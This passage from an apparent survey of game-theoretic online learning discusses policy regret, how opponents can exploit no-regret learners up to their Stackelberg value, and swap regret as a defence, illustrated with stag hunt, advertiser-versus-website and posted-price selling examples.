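Low regret against such a strong benchmark is impossible without further conditions. Suppose the player guesses which side of a coin the opponent has placed face up, and the opponent always chooses the side the player is less likely to guess. The player is wrong at least half the time on average, but a strategy that can change freely from round to round could guess right every time. The benchmark strategy therefore has to change slowly. It must also have imperfect memory, since it could otherwise tell the round from the length of the history and make the same perfect guesses. The opponent's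 memory has to be imperfect too, because an opponent could otherwise keep a reaction going by responding to its own past moves.

Liu and colleagues give three algorithms that work under stronger versions of these conditions. The first assumes access to a method for solving hard optimisation problems. The second minimises a simpler kind of regret that counts only single-round deviations. Its guarantee in a two-player game requires that no history changes the probability of any opponent move by more than a factor of 8/7, which rules out strategies like tit-for-tat. The third requires opponents to have limited memory, change their strategies slowly, and give every move some minimum probability. A tit-for-tat player who occasionally moves at random would qualify. To bring the average regret down to $\epsilon$, the third algorithm needs on the order of $\Delta/\epsilon^4$ rounds, where $\Delta$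 measures how much the opponents' strategies and the benchmark change during the game.

They tested the second algorithm on the stag hunt, in which two hunters each get 1 if both hunt a stag and 0.5 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts a stag, that hunter gets 0.1 and the other gets 0.8. The game is in equilibrium when both hunters make the same choice. Over 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, minimising the new regret more often led the players to the better equilibrium, in which both hunt a stag.

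### Opponents with a fixed response rule

Policy regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt T$ if the opponent always responds by the same rule. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, studies games in which each episode has several steps, the players' moves change a hidden state, and each player sees only partial signals of it. A self-driving car among drivers who adapt to it is one example. The opponent's response depends on the learner's policies in the last $m$ episodes, and a small change in those policies changes the response only slightly.

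The $T^{2/3}$ lower bound does not apply here, because it relies on costs that keep changing from round to round. In this setting the learner can estimate the game and the opponent's rule together, and the estimates stay valid. Each time the learner changes its policy, it discards the data from the first $m-1$ episodes, while the opponent's response settles. It therefore changes policy rarely, keeping each one for up to twice as many episodes as the previous limit and replacing it early only if the data contradict the model used to choose it. In a million episodes, at most about 21 policies can reach their limit. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt T$ growth, even if the players see the hidden state and the opponent never reacts.

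### Opponents who exploit low regret

A low-regret algorithm is predictable in the long run, and an opponent who understands it can exploit that predictability. Suppose an advertiser's algorithm decides whether to bid for each visitor to a website, and the website chooses whether to send a genuine visitor or a bot. The advertiser gets 1 if it bids for a genuine visitor or ignores a bot, and 0 otherwise. The website earns 2 whenever the advertiser bids, and saves 1 whenever it sends a bot.

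| Website's payoff, advertiser's payoff | Advertiser bids | Advertiser does not bid |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine visitor | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The website always gets 1 more by sending a bot. If both sides play their best replies, the website sends only bots, the advertiser never bids, and each gets 1 per round.

Now suppose the website sends bots at random in 45% of rounds. Bidding earns the advertiser 0.55 per round on average, and not bidding earns 0.45. Over a million rounds, an advertiser using Exp3 has pseudo-regret of at most 1,665, so on average it fails to bid at most 16,650 times. The website earns at least 2.41 per round, and the advertiser gets at most 0.55. If the advertiser never bid, the website would have no reason to send genuine visitors, and the advertiser would get 1. Regret doesn't include this possible gain because it ignores how the website would react.

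As the share of bots approaches 50%, the website's average payoff approaches 2.5. This is its *Stackelberg value*, the most it can earn by committing to a strategy if the other player then responds as well as possible. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that, under mild assumptions, an opponent can earn at least its Stackelberg value against any low-regret learner. If the learner has only two actions, the opponent cannot earn more.

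With three or more actions, the opponent can earn more if the learner is *mean-based*, meaning it nearly always plays the action with the best record so far. Hedge and Exp3 are mean-based. In the following game, the opponent's Stackelberg value is 2.

| Opponent's payoff, learner's payoff | Learner plays 1 | Learner plays 2 | Learner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays X | 2, 0.1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
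| Opponent plays Y | 2, −1 | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |

Suppose Hedge faces an opponent who plays X for 500,000 rounds and then Y for 500,000. In the first half, the learner settles on action 1, and that action's total payoff rises to 50,000. After the switch, action 1 loses this lead within 50,000 rounds. Action 2 would now be the best reply, but its total is still about 450,000 behind action 3's, so the learner plays action 3 almost until the end. The opponent earns about 2.9 per round over the whole game. The learner earns about 0, as would the best fixed action, so the learner's regret is low.

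Its swap regret is about 450,000, because playing action 2 wherever it played action 3 would have earned 1 more in each of those rounds. Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret. The algorithms that establish correlated equilibria therefore also protect against this kind of manipulation. These algorithms do not help the advertiser, because the website earns no more than its Stackelberg value.

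A player can have low regret without being exploitable in this way. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) studies a seller who repeatedly sells an item to a buyer whose value for it varies. Suppose the value is 1 or 2 with equal probability. In a single sale at a posted price, the seller can earn at most 1 on average, either by charging 1 and always selling or by charging 2 and selling half the time. The paper gives a low-regret algorithm for the buyer that limits the seller's revenue over $T$ rounds to $T$ times this amount, plus a term that grows more slowly than $T$.

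An opponent who does not know the learner's payoffs must discover them, and the learner can make this harder. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a learner who sets a regret budget and uses it to counter the opponent's exploration.

### What the objection leaves standing

The objection does not apply to proofs about fixed costs, because regret on the true costs then equals policy regret. The regret on the fake costs does not need a realistic interpretation.

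The value guarantee in zero-sum games also holds against opponents who react. In line with this, *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) includes a matching-pennies example in which strategic play against a low-regret learner gains at most order $\sqrt T$.

The same guarantee holds outside zero-sum games, but it ensures less. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure 1 per round whatever the opponent does, and a player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 104 in 100 rounds. The advertiser can secure 0.5 per round by tossing a coin, and it earns slightly more than that against the website.

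Convergence to equilibrium follows from adding up the players' regrets, so it doesn't depend on what would have happened if someone had played differently. But low regret need not lead players to a good equilibrium when there are several, and it can rule out cooperation that repeated play would otherwise support. Two low-regret players in the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting in nearly every round, because mutual defection is the game's only coarse correlated equilibrium.
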